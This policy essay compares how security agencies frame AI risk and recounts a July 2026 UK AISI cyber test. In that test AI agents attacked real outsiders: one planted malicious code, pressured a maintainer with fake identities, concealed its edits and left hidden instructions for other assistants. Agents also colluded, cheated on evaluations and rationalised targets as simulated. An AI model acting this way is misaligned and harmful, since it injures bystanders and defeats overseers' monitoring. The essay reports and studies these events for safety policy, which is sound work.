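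Other posts from the same period describe tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers and whether they can break out of a closed test environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's methods for testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. All of these tests examine risks that can arise without a terrorist or a foreign spy.

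The institute also continued to study ordinary users. It examined whether chatbots misinform voters, and whether the way people phrase a question makes a chatbot more likely to flatter them. In February 2026, it reported a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, done alongside a new government unit on the future of work. But no title since the renaming mentions discrimination, so the published work on that subject changed along with the wording.

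The institute has also raised substantial funding for alignment research, although the subject was missing from the list of risks that ministers gave when they renamed the institute. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make models act as intended, had raised £27 million with its partners and funded 60 projects.

The titles published on the institute's website probably understate how much it works on misuse, because a team that studies biological weapons may produce more secret work than a team that studies flattery. The posts do show that work on loss of control continued.

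Changes in shares can also mislead. Suppose a testing office has 20 staff, four of whom study loss of control. It then gets money for 20 more people and assigns them all to hacking. The share working on loss of control falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, although the same four people still do the same work. Hacking now dominates the office, but work on loss of control is worse off only if it would otherwise have received some of the new money.

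The same check is hardly possible in the United States because the Commerce centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. One piece of its later work became public in July 2026, when the British institute posted the two bodies' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment covered hacking, which fits the American centre's mission, and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. A single example can't show how the centre's staff divide their time.

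### Elections and real growth in hacking

The changes of 2025 followed elections, and Trump's officials would probably have stopped treating discrimination as an AI risk even if no security agency had existed. The change is therefore weak evidence about how security agencies influence which risks get attention.

Attackers have also become better at using AI, which would draw attention to hacking however AI risk was framed. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House homeland security subcommittee on June 4 that the group had caught criminals using AI to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google and the maker got it fixed first. It was the only confirmed case of its kind the group had seen. Joyce also described a North Korean group that sent thousands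 of repetitive prompts to analyse attack programs, and suspected Chinese hackers whose AI agent switched between tools on its own while probing Asian technology firms.

Google sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in the subject, but the cases are specific enough to take seriously. Another witness at the hearing, Chris Meserole, runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers support. He said that the hacking ability of models such as Mythos followed a long-standing trend and was no unexpected jump. If he is right, a sudden change in the technology can't explain Washington's sudden interest that spring. But steady progress can still reach a level that matters. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test, and officials may reasonably react to such a result.

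Growth in hacking explains why hacking gained attention. Politics and limited staff better explain why other risks lost it. Those risks are still as harmful as before, since North Korean hacking, for example, doesn't reduce the harm from a biased recruitment program.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the British institute's routine test of hacking ability produced evidence about loss of control. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers were comparing two simulated networks. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in each run an AI agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. They gave the agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do.

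Between July 25 and July 28, agents in ten of the runs targeted real people and organisations unconnected to the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or 21 per cent. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35, or about 3 per cent.

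In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts the first had left.

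The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. The institute has found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on an alert person.

Its security staff discovered the problem on July 28, when a general monitoring system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The staff stopped every run within an hour.

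The testers had designed the exercise to learn what a human attacker could do with the model, but the model attacked outsiders without a human attacker. They hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute had reported a warning sign on July 21, a week before the discovery, when it said that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In this case a security framing did narrow what people looked for, even though the organisation already had a team working on loss of control.

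The test's design partly explains the misbehavior. In some runs, a set-up mistake led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and a nearly impossible task may encourage drastic methods. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Replaying the attack

The institute then investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting the limits people have set. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it honestly mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

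When an AI agent works on a long task, software summarizes its earlier work so that the agent can continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

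With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 trials. Yet when they stopped the task and asked it directly, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, once about four of the statements had been added. An evaluator who tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have concluded that it understood the rules.

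The model's explanations were also one-sided. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument they saw, all of which supported the convenient conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". The pattern is persuasive, though they compiled the list themselves and had little information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

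Bad reasoning of this kind can also make monitoring fail. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model had written a justification for it.

To see whether the behaviour was limited to one model, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

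| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
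| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attacked, but Opus 5.5 had a better reason. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead.

Even that reason should be treated with caution. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may just recognise the test. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks may partly reflect a belief that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described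 its target as simulated when it was a real person.

An ordinary hacking score would have shown none of this, because it measures only whether the agent got the protected data. Any agency that runs such tests could easily also report how often the agent went outside the permitted targets. If the fictional model Kestrel solved 32 of 50 tasks and went outside the permitted targets in six of the 50 runs, a power company would want to know both numbers. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA counts anything similar in its classified test.

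### What a security framing is good for

The incident also supplies an argument in favour of security agencies. Computer security specialists assume that any program on a network might misbehave, so they build barriers and alarms. An alarm of this kind caught Mythos 5. The institute has since made the same assumption in its tests, and no longer relies on a model to stay within limits that it is able to break. Security officers already treat software with the suspicion that researchers on loss of control spent years asking developers to apply to their own models.

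*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a broad research agenda published in July, includes some items that deal only with threats from adversaries, such as a national deterrence strategy and the sharing of classified intelligence with AI companies. Other items would help whether the danger came from a spy or from the model itself, including limits on what AI agents may do to one another and mathematical proofs that a system is secure.

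Security is also one of the few AI subjects on which Republicans and Democrats can work together. The House committee voted unanimously for the terrorism assessment bill, and members of both parties have jointly sponsored several of the bills on testing and emergency shutdowns. There is no comparable coalition in Washington against discrimination by AI. A tester who wants to study loss of control may win more support by presenting it as a security problem, as Britain's institute has in effect done since 2025.

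Funding is the weakest part of this argument in the American case. Security language may help to win a budget, but only if someone requests one, and Trump's June order provided no new money. Britain's latest budget, by contrast, provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

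### Harms without an enemy

The main objection is that counterterrorism analysts' usual formula assigns zero risk to the many harms that have no attacker. A model can harm people because it is badly made, because its owner uses it carelessly, or because it works as intended and puts them out of a job.

If recruitment software screened two million job applications a year and wrongly rejected one in every hundred because of the applicant's age, it would wrongly reject 20,000 applications. No single case would alarm an intelligence officer, and no foreign government would be to blame, but the total harm could easily exceed that of a cyberattack that closes a company for a week.

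Leaving such harms out of a security agency's remit is sensible if another body covers them. An employment regulator is better qualified than the NSA to examine recruitment software. The danger is that a government treats its security programme as its entire AI policy. Britain at least paired its AI testers with a unit on the future of work. In the United States, Biden's instructions on workers and civil rights ended when the order containing them was revoked, and Executive Order 14409 replaced only some of the security parts. Older anti-discrimination laws still apply, but they don't require anyone to test new models for discrimination.

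Security agencies' habit of secrecy can also harm work on misuse, their own subject. The institute could learn from the July incident because it gave two sets of researchers the full transcripts, shared them with the independent group METR, and told the public what had gone wrong. An agency that classified its tests might have fixed its own network and told nobody. Other evaluators were using the same permissive settings at the time, so the warning was more valuable to them than secrecy could have been to the institute.

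Security measures don't solve the underlying problem either. A tester can cut a model off from the internet for three days, but a company that uses an agent to order supplies can't, because the agent has to deal with outsiders to do its job. Safety then depends partly on the model's alignment, and improving alignment is a research problem that intelligence about foreign hackers won't solve.

### Loss of control in autumn 2026

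Britain has gone furthest in treating loss of control as a matter for the state. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways nobody could be sure of controlling. The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks in a letter published that afternoon. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

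Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement in 2027, of which only the last is specifically about misuse. The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

But his firmer commitments were about attacks. He ordered a review of every department's defences in response to a cyberattack on the work and pensions department, which he thought AI had probably made possible. A bill before Parliament would require essential services such as water and energy companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office announced no equivalent duty for developers who lose control of a model, so hacking still gets much more attention in British law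 than loss of control does.

China's priorities are less clear. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials could add loss of control over AI to their existing work without renaming it. But in the texts that Guo and Zhang studied, which end in 2025, the most influential terms concerned generated content and how to label it. This suggests that the government was mainly concerned with what Chinese chatbots publish.

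American security officials have mostly treated loss of control as a problem to deal with after it happens. The NSA and CISA helped to write October's guidance on AI systems that act without authorisation. Clayton's task force warned companies against reporting such incidents late, and has commissioned a study that includes control over models. But the official threshold for review before release is still based only on hacking ability. A model like Mythos 5 would probably cross it, but Trump's order doesn't require reviewers to check whether the model attacks bystanders. A model that was worse at hacking but ignored its instructions just as readily wouldn't qualify for review.
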